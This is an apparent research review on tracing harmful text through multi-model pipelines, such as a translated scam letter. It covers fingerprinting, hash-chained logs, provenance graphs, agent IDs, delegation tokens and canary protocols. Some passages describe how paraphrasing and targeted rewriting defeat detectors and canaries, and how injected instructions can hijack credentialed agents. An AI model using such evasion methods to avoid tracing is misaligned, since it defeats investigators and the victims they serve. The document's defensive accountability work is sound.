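Fingerprinting needs a reasonable amount of text, especially after rewriting. Modarres and colleagues took 50-word extracts from responses that they had paraphrased and stripped of surface cues. A classifier identified the right model out of eight for about 22% of extracts from the beginning or middle of a response, and 27% of those from the end. It identified the right model for about 50% of the full responses, which were all at least 400 words long. Agent D's chat messages would be at the bottom of this range.

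Short texts are much easier to attribute when they have not been rewritten and the method has plenty of samples to learn from. Ko and colleagues' method identified the right model family out of five for 99.7% of texts that were 90 to 220 words long. It had about 30,000 training texts per family, while Modarres and colleagues had about 640 per model.

The task also matters. When Modarres and colleagues trained their classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, it was right 75.5% of the time on average. One of the four sets was divided by type of task:

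| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argument and advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining source notes | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a passage | 35.9% |

A model that rewrites a passage has fewer choices to make, so less of its style shows. The classifier recognised only 12.5% of GPT-4.1's rewrites, the same as guessing. In the running example, A wrote the letter freely, while B and C had to work from existing text, so A's style would be easier to recognise in its letter than B's and C's would be in their versions. This would help an investigator who has A's original letter, but not one who has to identify B and C before reconstructing the chain.

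### Transfer between languages

An investigator may have samples of a model's writing in English but a suspicious text in another language. Modarres and colleagues translated their prompts into Persian and Chinese and had the eight models answer in those languages. A classifier trained and tested in the same language scored 86.4% for Persian and 83.6% for Chinese, about as well as in English. Classifiers trained in one language and tested in another scored between 20% and 39%, depending on the pair. Some of the stylistic features relied on a tool for English grammar, which may have made transfer between languages look harder than it is.

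Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) obtained better results with much longer texts in *MultiGhostBench*. They had five models write 928 books, averaging about 59,000 words each, in six languages. They scored classifiers by macro-F1, which is 1 when a classifier attributes every book to the right model. A classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, scored 0.98 on Spanish books after training on Italian ones. Chinese was the hardest language to transfer to, averaging 0.58 even with more training data.

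These two studies show whether a model has similar habits when it writes in different languages, which could help an investigator with English samples of B to recognise B's Portuguese writing. Neither study translated the models' own writing, so Sun and colleagues' test on translated responses is more relevant to identifying A as the source of text that B has translated.

### New versions and unknown models

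Vendors keep releasing new models, so a classifier can go out of date. Ko and colleagues designed their method, ATLAS, to cope with this. For each family, they train a small add-on that makes an open-weight model better at predicting that family's text. To test a new text, they run the model with each add-on in turn and record how well it predicts each token, given the ones before it:

ℓₖ,ₜ = log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, family k).

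A family gets a score of 1 for a token if its add-on predicted that token best, and a lower score if other add-ons did better. ATLAS averages these scores over the text and chooses the family with the highest average. Because no token can count for more than 1, a few unusual words can't determine the result.

Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on the oldest of four versions from each family and tested it on the other three. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 84.3%, and to 74.3% when the type of text was also new. The best competing method reached 72.0% and 65.3% in the same two tests. When only the type of text was new, ATLAS's accuracy was still 98.0%, so new model releases are a bigger concern for investigators than new types of text.

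Attribution is less reliable when the list of candidates omits the model that wrote the text. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. Ko and colleagues let a version of ATLAS reject a text if none of its add-ons improved on the plain model's predictions. With GPT, Claude and Gemini as the candidates, it rejected most texts from two models with no reported link to those families, but at most 0.4% of the texts from seven recent Chinese models. It attributed 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts to Claude, along with 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's and 84.7% of GLM 5.2's. Ko and colleagues treat these figures as a measure of resemblance and don't assume that the Chinese developers trained on Claude's output. Even so, an investigator who left Kimi off the list could pursue the wrong company.

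*Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested open-set attribution by holding out each of ten models in turn. Strong existing methods lost up to 70% of their performance on the missing model's books, even with ample training data. The paper proposed an alternative, TRACE, which uses a small language model to measure how predictable each word of a text is. TRACE then maps how predictable and surprising words follow one another, and compares the map with those of known models. Greco and colleagues later found that one version of TRACE scored from 0.05 in Italian to 0.96 in Spanish on unseen models.

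Greco and colleagues also found that a simpler method often worked, in which a classifier declines to name a model if its confidence is below a set threshold. With 10 to 30 training books per model, a classifier based on short sequences of words and characters scored at least 0.94 on unseen models in five of the six languages, and 0.73 in Russian. The XLM-RoBERTa classifier, which transferred better between languages, dropped from 1.00 to 0.33 on English books when the author was an unseen model.

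The simpler classifier had the opposite weakness. After training on Italian, it scored 0.96 on English and Spanish books when it had to name a model, but zero when it could decline to name one. A threshold that suited one language led it to reject books in another. It is unclear whether a threshold would work as well on a 300-word letter as on a whole book.

Radvand and Duenyas (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, also developed statistical tests for whether one particular model wrote a text, which don't require a list of alternatives. An investigator can set the false-positive rate, much as with a watermark, and they prove that both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. The proof assumes that any other source is statistically distinguishable from the model under test. It also concerns text as the model generated it, so it could apply to A's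 English letter but not to B's translation.

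## The case for logging every model call and handoff

Logs are stored outside the text, unlike watermarks and fingerprints. If someone stored the input and output of every model call, an investigator can start with the harmful message, find the call that produced it, and then find the call that produced that call's input. The investigator repeats this until reaching a call whose input came from no earlier model. Supporters of logging therefore argue that rewriting doesn't hide any step in the chain.

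If logs include the input and output of every call, an investigator can link the calls by looking for identical text, because a rewriter changes the wording within its own call. When model B translates A's English letter into Portuguese, for example, B's logged input is the same English text that A wrote, so the investigator doesn't have to judge whether an English and a Portuguese sentence mean the same thing. Matching by meaning becomes necessary only when a record is missing or someone edited the text between calls.

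### What the log has to contain

Each record needs the agent instance (the particular running copy of an agent, which a company can connect to an account), the model version, the parent call that supplied the text, the full input and output, the time, and a hash of the previous record. For the investment scam, the main part of the log would look like this:

| Call | Model | Parent | Input | Output |
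|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | The operator's request | English letter |
| 2 | B | 1 | Instruction to translate, and the English letter | Portuguese letter |
| 3 | C | 2 | Instruction to shorten, and the Portuguese letter | Main points |
| 4 | D | 3 | Instruction to contact people, and the main points | Chat messages |

Suppose one company runs all four models. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, the only one of their three arrangements in which a single organisation can reach every agent. The police officer gives the company the wording of a message and the time it arrived. The company searches its outputs for that wording, finds call 4, and follows each call's parent back to call 1. If the operator asked only for "a persuasive investment letter", the fake company first appears in A's output, and A is the originator. If the operator's request already contained the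 fake company and its promised returns, a person supplied the content.

Removing any one field weakens the investigation:

| Missing field | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|
| Agent instance | Call 1 shows that A wrote the letter, but thousands of customers may use A, and nothing connects the call to one of them. |
| Model version | The company can't rerun the request on the same model or check whether that version wrote similar letters for others. |
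| Parent call | The company has to join the calls by comparing texts, which is ambiguous if several jobs contained the same letter. |
| Input | C's record contains the false claims, but the company can't tell whether C received them or invented them. |
| Output | The company knows that someone asked A for a letter, but not whether A wrote it or refused. The wording on the phone no longer leads to call 4. |
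| Time | The company can't compare a call with the moment the message arrived, or tell which of two similar letters came first. |
| Previous hash | Someone could alter or delete call 1 without leaving a trace. |

Companies often fail to keep track of model versions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank needs to know which model version and prompt template the chatbot was using when it made the recommendation. In many real deployments, staff would have to piece this together from configuration files, software logs and email threads. The paper also proposes recording who approved each version and on what conditions, so that reviewers can identify the people responsible.

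The hashes form a chain, since each record contains the hash of the one before it:

prevᵢ = H(recordᵢ₋₁).

Changing one character of call 1 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in call 2. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this in *Agent Flight Recorder* on a log of 10,000 synthetic events. They edited or deleted an event at ten positions, and the chain exposed the change at nine of them. It missed the change to the final event because no later record contained that event's hash. Storing a hash for each batch of events closed that gap. A chain still can't reveal an action that bypassed the recorder, and an operator who controls the whole log could build a second, consistent log.

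Recording these fields takes little time or storage. The complete system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so a million events would need about half a gigabyte, not counting full texts stored separately. The fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a keyword search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 events, only one of them correct, while a lookup on the relevant field returned only that event. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the incident and the queries, and they compared their system with plain text logs rather than a mature auditing product, so the difference would probably be smaller in real investigations.

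Context compaction also needs a record, because it rewrites an agent's history without involving any other model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording which identifiers and instructions each compaction kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript. An investigator could then see whether the agent lost an instruction or ignored it.

### From a chain to a graph

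Recording a single parent is enough when each model works on one text, but agent D might combine C's main points with a web page, a list of contacts and something it stored last week. A provenance graph records all of these inputs by giving every piece of data and every model call its own node, and linking each call to the data it used and produced.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the World Wide Web Consortium's general standard for provenance graphs. The standard has three kinds of node: entities (data), activities (processes that use or generate data) and agents (the people or software responsible). PROV-AGENT adds nodes for AI agents, their tools, model calls, prompts and responses. The graph records that a model call *used* a prompt and a particular model and *generated* a response, and it attributes the response to the agent. If a tool relied on that response,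 the graph also links the tool's action to the model call.

To trace a message, the investigator follows these links backwards from D's sending tool to the model call behind it, then to the prompt and everything it contained, including C's main points. Following the links forwards from A's letter would show where else it went, including other translations and other victims. The forward search matters in a fraud case because the first person to complain is rarely the only victim.

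Souza and colleagues demonstrated the method on a workflow modelled on metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A language model chooses the settings for each layer, partly based on its earlier choices, so one mistake can affect every later layer. The graph let them retrieve the prompt and response behind a suspicious choice and trace bad data to its source. They call the evaluation preliminary and report no accuracy figures.

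Even a complete graph may not show where a particular claim came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes execution provenance, the full record of what happened and what influenced what, from evidence tracing, which keeps only the links showing that a source supports or contradicts a claim or supplied its content. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Likewise, a link from the web page to D's message shows that D had the page in its prompt, but not that the promise of 12% monthly returns came from that page.

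Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of provenance. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some. Still, nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often an investigator with a provenance graph would reach the right source.

### Matching sentences to their sources

LMLineage, Hou and colleagues' system for linking an agent's sentences to their sources, runs alongside the agent and doesn't need access to the model's internals. For each output sentence, it does the following:

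1. It represents every word in the sentence and in each input document as an embedding, and measures how close each pair of words is in meaning.
2. In each document, it looks for the run of consecutive words, called a window, that best covers the sentence. A window's score is the average similarity between each word of the sentence and its closest match in the window, multiplied by the square root of the window's length.
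3. It compares an embedding of the whole sentence with an embedding of each document's best window, and chooses the document with the highest similarity.
4. It uses that similarity as its confidence in the source, and assigns the remainder to the model's own knowledge.

In one real session, for instance, LMLineage attributed a sentence 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model.

Hou and colleagues measured how often the method correctly identified whether an answer came from the user's prompt, the web or the model's own knowledge. Accuracy was 79% for answers by GPT-4o mini, 72% for a Qwen model and 66% for a DeepSeek model, or 72.5% on average. When they replayed the GPT-4o mini answers as longer sessions, accuracy fell to between 55% and 63%. That is too low to settle a disputed case, particularly as the confidence scores were a poor guide to which source was right.

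The system often confused web pages with the user's question. In an investigation, this kind of error might lead a company to blame a customer for something that came from a web page.

Comparing each sentence with every sentence in every document did worse, averaging 49.7%. A web page might have thousands of sentences and the user's prompt only two or three, so the web page was more likely to contain the closest match by chance. This method was also slow, averaging 206 to 355 seconds per case, compared with 12 to 15 for the windows. On a live system without a graphics processor, LMLineage took a median of 8.7 seconds per job, and 168 seconds for a job with 70 sentences and 41 documents. The matching happens afterwards, so the agent doesn't have to wait for it.

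Hou and colleagues used embeddings partly because word matching fails across languages. But all the sentences with known sources were Chinese, and they did not measure accuracy on translations. So it is unclear how well LMLineage would match one of B's Portuguese sentences to A's English letter.

### Searching everything a vendor's models have written

LMLineage searches only the documents that an agent had in front of it. If a text arrives from outside, a vendor may have to search everything its models have ever written. Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed doing this as a way to detect AI-written text. The vendor turns each stored output into a vector yᵢ, does the same for the suspicious text to get q, and finds the highest similarity:

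score = maxᵢ (q · yᵢ) / (|q| |yᵢ|).

If the score exceeds a threshold, the vendor concludes that one of its models wrote the text. Krishna and colleagues compared this kind of embedding search with BM25, an older method that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. They generated answers of about 300 tokens with three models, had another model paraphrase them, and set the false-positive rate at 1%. The table shows how many of the heaviest paraphrases each search detected, with the range across the three models.

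| Stored outputs | BM25 | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 from one model | 96.2–97.8% | 85.1–87.7% |
| 9,000 from three models answering the same questions | 94.4–96.0% | 75.4–84.6% |
| 3,000 from one model and 43,000 shared chatbot responses | 95.5–97.5% | 84.7–84.9% |

A red-green watermark caught only a little over half of the same paraphrases for the two models that used it. This is probably the best single result in favour of using logs to trace paraphrased text.

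BM25 beat the embeddings, which is surprising given how badly word matching did in Hou and colleagues' tests. A likely reason is that a 300-token answer contains names and technical terms that a paraphraser has to keep, while a single sentence may contain none. In a translation, BM25 would have little besides those names to match. A vendor searching for A's English letter with B's Portuguese text would therefore need a multilingual embedding search, which Krishna and colleagues did not test.

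The detector also checks only whether the best score is high enough. Tracing requires the best match to be the right record, because the vendor will look up the account attached to it. A vendor with thousands of similar scam letters on file could correctly conclude that its model wrote the text and still identify the wrong customer.

Larger databases make false matches more likely. If each unrelated record has a probability p of exceeding the threshold, and the records are independent, the probability of at least one false match among N records is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about Np when Np is small. To keep that probability at 1% with 15 million records, p can be no more than about one in 1.5 billion. At five million outputs a day, which Krishna and colleagues considered conservative in 2023, p could be no more than about one in 180 billion for a year's records. The vendor has to raise the threshold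 as the database grows, so more paraphrases fall below it.

Krishna and colleagues measured this loss by growing a database of stored outputs from one million to 15 million. Detection fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for text in the style of Project Gutenberg books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia-style text. They noted that only a vendor could test a database of billions. A false-positive rate of 1% is too high for mass screening, so the method is better suited to checking a single suspicious text on request.

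Repeated rewriting seems harder to trace. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports a later experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut retrieval accuracy by 75%. It was unclear whether the paraphrases had lost the original meaning or the search had failed to recognise it. If the meaning was lost, the result is less relevant to tracing harmful output, because a text has to keep its harmful content to cause harm.

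Short paraphrases are also hard to detect. When Krishna and colleagues searched two million outputs using only the first 20 words of each paraphrase, they detected less than a quarter. Detection levelled off at around 50 tokens. Agent D's messages may be shorter than that, but D's vendor can look for their exact wording and then read the longer text that D received. Investigators would have to search by meaning from the chat messages alone only if D were self-hosted. If someone had planted a canary, a vendor would have something more distinctive to search for.

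### Signed records inside files

A file can carry part of its own history. The main standard for this is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software that supports it adds a manifest to the file, a set of statements about how the content was made, such as that an AI system generated it. The manifest includes a hash of the content and a digital signature, so anyone can check who signed it and whether the content has changed since. A later program can add its own manifest that refers to the earlier one.

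The EU's code of practice doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers it the only technology that meets the code's requirements for signed metadata.

Suppose A's letter is a signed PDF. If the operator uploads the file to B and B's vendor has signed the code, the vendor must try to preserve the manifest. If the operator instead pastes the letter's text into B's chat window, B receives the text without the manifest, so B's vendor has nothing to preserve. A surviving manifest would probably identify A's vendor but not the customer, because the code encourages vendors to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata.

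According to the law firm PLMJ, the code treats logging as more suitable for text than for images or sound, but not as sufficient by itself. Freshfields notes that the first draft required logging "where necessary", but under the final version a vendor can comply without keeping a searchable copy of anything its models write.

### What EU law requires companies to record

The AI Act's separate record-keeping rules apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone qualifies for credit. *Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't generally require full inputs and outputs to be logged. It specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric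 identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to each match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The same minimum applies to organisations that use high-risk systems, according to BAUER GROUP's company compliance page, *Record-Keeping*.

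None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and a year later for those that are safety components of regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on EUR-Lex, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

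The investment scam would probably fall outside the rules even after those dates, because writing, translating and summarising a letter are not high-risk uses. The vendors of A, B and C will therefore have logs only if they chose to keep them or another law required them to.

### Storage, privacy and deletion

Storage is the weakest objection to logging. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that all of ChatGPT's output would take up about five terabytes a month, assuming two billion visits and 500 tokens per visit. Agents produce much more text, and a full log also contains inputs. But even a thousand times as much would be five petabytes a month, and they put Google's search index at over 100 petabytes. They also estimated that searching a month of ChatGPT's output would take about 130 seconds on a laptop. Checks that scan content or call another model add more delay than recording does.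 *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for scanning an action before it runs, more than 100 times the delay from a hash-chained log.

Privacy is a more serious problem. A log that can expose a fraudster also contains other customers' medical questions, legal drafts and private messages. Google DeepMind gave this as a reason to prefer watermarks.

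A company could keep only hashes in the main log and store the texts elsewhere, or delete them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes a separate hash for each segment of an agent's input. B's input contains an instruction as well as A's letter, so a hash of the whole input would not match a hash of the letter. With separate hashes, a company could show that B received A's exact text without keeping the texts themselves. But changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, so if the operator edited the letter before sending it to B, the hashes would no longer connect the two calls. A company that had deleted the texts could not search them for a similar letter.

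Encryption keeps the texts available while limiting who can read them. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, which they derive from a batch key, and they derive the batch key from a master secret. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't work out the others. But a court that obtained the batch key could read the whole batch. Encryption also makes retrieval harder, because the vendor has to either decrypt the texts to search them or keep a searchable index of their meaning, which is itself sensitive.

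Krishna and colleagues suggest restricting the search to trusted users, limiting the number of queries, and answering only yes or no. These limits would stop outsiders from reading stored conversations, though a police officer who received a "yes" would need a further legal step to identify the account. Krishna and colleagues also suggest removing private details from the stored text. That protects customers, but it could remove the names and figures most likely to survive rewriting, which would leave BM25 with less to match.

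A log is useful only until the company deletes it. In 2023, OpenAI kept conversations for at least 30 days even when users had opted out of saving them, according to Krishna and colleagues. But someone who invests in a fake company may not discover the fraud until a promised payment fails to arrive months later. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can order some companies to retain data, but only to check compliance with the Act. An officer investigating the scam would need a preservation order under a different law, and would first have to know which vendors to send it to.

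## The case for identifying agents and the accounts behind them

Supporters of agent identification want tracing to lead to a deployment, meaning a particular agent that someone has set to work, and to the account behind it. They favor this because a vendor can suspend an account and a court can order the vendor to reveal who pays for it, while an investigator can't fine or sue a translation model. They see little point in studying a message's prose to work out where it came from, since other models may have rewritten it.

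Agents could carry IDs that the people and services they deal with can check. This requires the operator's cooperation, or services that insist on an ID. If an agent has no ID, an investigator could plant a canary in something it will read and ask vendors to search their logs for the canary, which requires the vendor's help but not the operator's.

### What an agent ID contains

An agent ID combines a unique identifier with information about the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. All instances of a system would share part of the identifier, and the rest would be unique to each instance. The attached information could include documentation of the system, a record of earlier incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

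The company that runs the agent for its users would attach the ID, because it already sees everything the agent produces. In a request to a website, the ID could be a header, which is a line of data sent with the request. IDs can therefore cover actions as well as text, as Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents*. These actions include bank transfers, which can't be watermarked the way a letter can.

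An agent can carry an ID without revealing its user's name to everyone who sees the ID. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare linking an agent to a legal identity with registering a car. Anyone can read a number plate, but the registry holds the owner's details. A trusted intermediary could likewise hold the names of agents' users and release a user's name when a victim takes legal action.

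The links between parent and child agents matter most for tracing. *IDs for AI Systems* describes an imaginary user who tells an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent creates sub-agents, possibly at several companies, and each makes calls through a telephone service that records the sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably have traced the calls through internet addresses anyway, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

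Existing login systems don't connect an agent's activity across services or connect a sub-agent to its parent. Many services, for example, use OAuth, a standard that lets people give software limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. An OAuth token can identify an agent to one service, but it can't make either connection.

In the running example, a parent link would exist if one agent had created the others. If the operator ran A, B, C and D separately and pasted text from one to the next, there would be no link to record. A fraudster also has no reason to give agents IDs unless the messaging service requires them. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could limit how fast agents without IDs can act, but they recommend only limited experiments for now and would still let such agents in. They also warn that someone could use another person's ID to commit a crime, so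 an ID should not be the only evidence against its owner.

### One request through three agents

Digital signatures make IDs harder to fake. The holder of an ID has a private key for signing messages, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Many proposals combine three tools:

- A decentralised identifier, or DID, is an identifier that its holder creates from a public key. It leads to a document listing the holder's public keys. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue that this suits agents better than centrally issued names, since people can copy or retire agents within moments on platforms that don't trust each other.
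- A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder. A vendor might issue one stating that agent A belongs to a customer whose identity it has checked. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, propose a credential that records which agent created a sub-agent, and when.
- A delegation token is a signed permission to do something on someone else's behalf. An agent can pass on part of that permission to another agent.

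Suppose the operator of the investment scam used agents with all three. Leaving out C to keep the chain short, a request would travel as follows:

1. The operator signs a token that lets A write a letter, have it translated, and have up to 500 messages sent before 6 p.m.
2. A signs a token that lets B translate the letter and arrange for the messages, and attaches the operator's token.
3. B signs a token that lets D send up to 300 messages, and attaches the two earlier tokens.
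4. D asks the messaging service to deliver a message. It signs the request with its own key and attaches all three tokens.

The service then works backwards. It checks D's signature on the request, B's signature on D's token, A's signature on B's token, and the operator's signature on A's token. It also checks that no agent passed on more than it had:

permissions of D ⊆ permissions of B ⊆ permissions of A.

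*AgentCap* (2026), a similar design, also checks at every step whether anyone has revoked the permission. If any check fails, the whole chain is invalid. For instance, B could not give D permission to send 1,000 messages.

With a valid chain, the messaging service could identify the operator behind the request before delivering anything. As with complete logs, the translation would not hide the operator. This is the strongest argument for agent IDs, but it depends on every agent taking part. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent after it.

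Delegation records could also help a vendor stop the fraud without harming other customers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that revokes individual links in a delegation chain. B could then keep working for any honest customers who were also using it.

### Progress on standards

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources up to April 2026 and found no deployed protocol that could prove, three or four handoffs down a chain, which person had authorised a particular agent to take a particular action. OAuth handles one handoff well, but no widely used token carries the full history of a longer chain. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions, so software can't reliably tell whether "contact customers" is broader or narrower than "send messages".

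Otsuka and colleagues name four other gaps:

- An agent's credentials remain valid even if hidden instructions on a web page have taken control of it.
- Many copies of an agent can use the same credential, so the credential may not identify one instance.
- Organisations often can't see what their agents are doing, and strict ID rules may drive employees to use unapproved agents that nobody logs.
- The cost of checking credentials across very large numbers of agents is unclear.

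Current practice is well behind the proposals. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. An API key works like a password for software, so when several agents share one, it doesn't identify which of them acted. Only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between agents.

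By April, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, had received a draft that proposed giving agents short-lived credentials tied to the running program, along with credentials that link each agent to its owner. But the draft was an individual submission rather than an agreed standard, and its security section was still marked as unwritten. The payments company Block already uses several of the underlying technologies in production.

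The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it asked basic questions, such as which information an agent's identity must include and whether that identity should change from task to task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate the technology. NIST offers a summary of the comments and invites more on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is now the US government's term for AI).

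Companies have moved faster on payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists a Google protocol in which users sign their authorisation for a purchase, a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe, and a Visa protocol that identifies agents to merchants. These could help trace an agent that buys something, but not agent D, which only sends messages.

Proposals for longer chains continue to appear. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that they broadly agree that a token should preserve the chain, narrow permissions at each handoff, tie them to a task, and leave evidence for auditors. It cautions that this agreement comes from a few early sources. Adoption also depends on the receiving services, which would have to check the tokens.

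### Signatures and rewritten content

Even a complete chain identifies only who sent a request and who authorised it. The credentials need not be linked to anything the agent writes afterwards. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes adding that link. The hosting company's software hashes each output and signs the hash, so the agent never handles the signing key. If the police officer had the Portuguese letter, she could then prove that B's host had released exactly that text.

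The proof would not cover the English original, which has a different hash. The delegation record would show that B was working for A, but not which of them introduced the fake company. To find out, the officer would need logs containing both texts.

A delegation record can also name the wrong parent. A criminal who stole the signing key of B's host could create a record that named an innocent customer's agent as the parent. Liu and Yu compared three ways of linking records. Two relied only on the child's signature and would accept the false parent. The third also required the parent's signature and rejected the false parent, but it fails if someone steals both keys. In a live test of the third design, all 30 tasks passed verification, and the extra protection added little time. The average task took 813 milliseconds instead of 771.

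### The canary protocol

With a canary, the investigator supplies the text and follows it to the model, so it doesn't matter how often other models rewrote the message that the victim received. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders, but argue that this is too slow for the number of incidents that agents can cause.

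Their protocol involves a vendor, an operator, an agent, a victim, and an authority such as a police force or a platform's abuse team. The authority can contact the agent and the vendor can see the account, but neither can match the two alone. In the running example, the protocol would work like this:

1. The police officer, writing from the victim's phone, sends D a reply that contains a canary.
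2. She notes the time τ (tau) at which D read the reply. She sends every participating vendor the canary and a time window from τ − δ to τ + δ, where δ allows for delays and differences between clocks.
3. Each vendor searches the inputs of all sessions that were active in that window.
4. A vendor that finds matches ranks them. It can warn or suspend the account itself, or pass the result to the officer for further investigation or legal process.

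The officer can do this only if D reads replies. If an agent can't be contacted, the authority has to leave the canary somewhere the agent is likely to go. A company under attack, as Hugging Face was in 2026, could put one in a file that the intruding agent will probably open. The company would then record when the file is read. If the guess about the agent's route is wrong, the canary goes unread, but no one is falsely accused.

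The simplest canary is a lexical one, an exact string of characters. The officer might mention a reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19, which is very unlikely to occur in anyone else's conversation. The vendor can find it with an ordinary text search.

But a lexical canary fails if anything changes the string before it reaches the vendor. This can happen by accident, for example when speech recognition mistranscribes a code or an agent summarises a long conversation. A paraphrase can also remove the code while keeping the rest of the message. Chocron and colleagues therefore use lexical canaries only for operators who aren't trying to avoid detection.

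A semantic canary is a property of the content, such as the writer's mood, conversational habits or way of framing a topic. A paraphrase of an anxious message is usually still anxious, so a classifier can recognise the property after the words have changed. Many people write anxious messages, however, so a single property can't identify a session. The authority uses a combination:

1. It draws up a list of n possible properties. For conversations, Chocron and colleagues used 30.
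2. It secretly picks k of them at random and writes messages that have all k properties.
3. The vendor reports a match if it detects at least m of the k properties in a session.

With n = 30 and k = 5, there are 142,506 possible combinations. Suppose each property occurs in a fifth of ordinary conversations, independently of the others. At least three of the chosen five would then occur in about 5.8% of conversations, and at least four in about 0.7%. Raising m therefore reduces false matches, but the vendor will also miss more conversations in which the classifier overlooked a property.

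Against an operator who is trying to avoid detection, security depends on keeping secret which properties were chosen, and the list they were chosen from can be public. The properties should be about equally common and look natural in context, so that none stands out. They should also matter to the agent's task, so that removing them makes the agent less effective. For example, a scam agent that no longer receives any sign of the victim's mood will find it harder to write a persuasive reply.

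### Detection and false matches

Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they placed in a conversation and every random identifier they placed in a server's response, as long as nothing had altered the input. Results on web pages depended on how the agent processed the page. Simple text extraction kept nearly all of the visible canaries they plotted. When a language model extracted the text, each of these canaries was kept more than 60% of the time.

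They tested semantic canaries on synthetic conversations, real web pages, and an agent solving hacking exercises. Each test used five canaries. The table shows how often the vendor's classifier found the marked session without rewriting and after two kinds of rewriting. In the targeted test, the operator knew the full list of properties but not which five the authority had chosen.

| Setting | Canaries needed for a match | No rewriting | General rewriting | Targeted rewriting | False matches, no rewriting |
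|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rewriting did little damage, which supports the claim that semantic canaries survive paraphrase. Targeted rewriting did much more damage in conversations, the setting closest to the scam, where the vendor found fewer than one in five marked sessions. Web pages held up better because they repeat their purpose in headings, menus and body text. In a separate test on conversations with nine canaries, targeted rewriting reduced detection only from 100% to 84.7%. The authority would probably need more canaries to trace a determined operator, which would require a longer exchange with the agent.

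The results for web pages and hacking exercises may be too favourable. The marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to work with, and Chocron and colleagues did not compare them at equal length. They also had only 150 unmarked hacking sessions for estimating the false-match rate, so one extra error would change that rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

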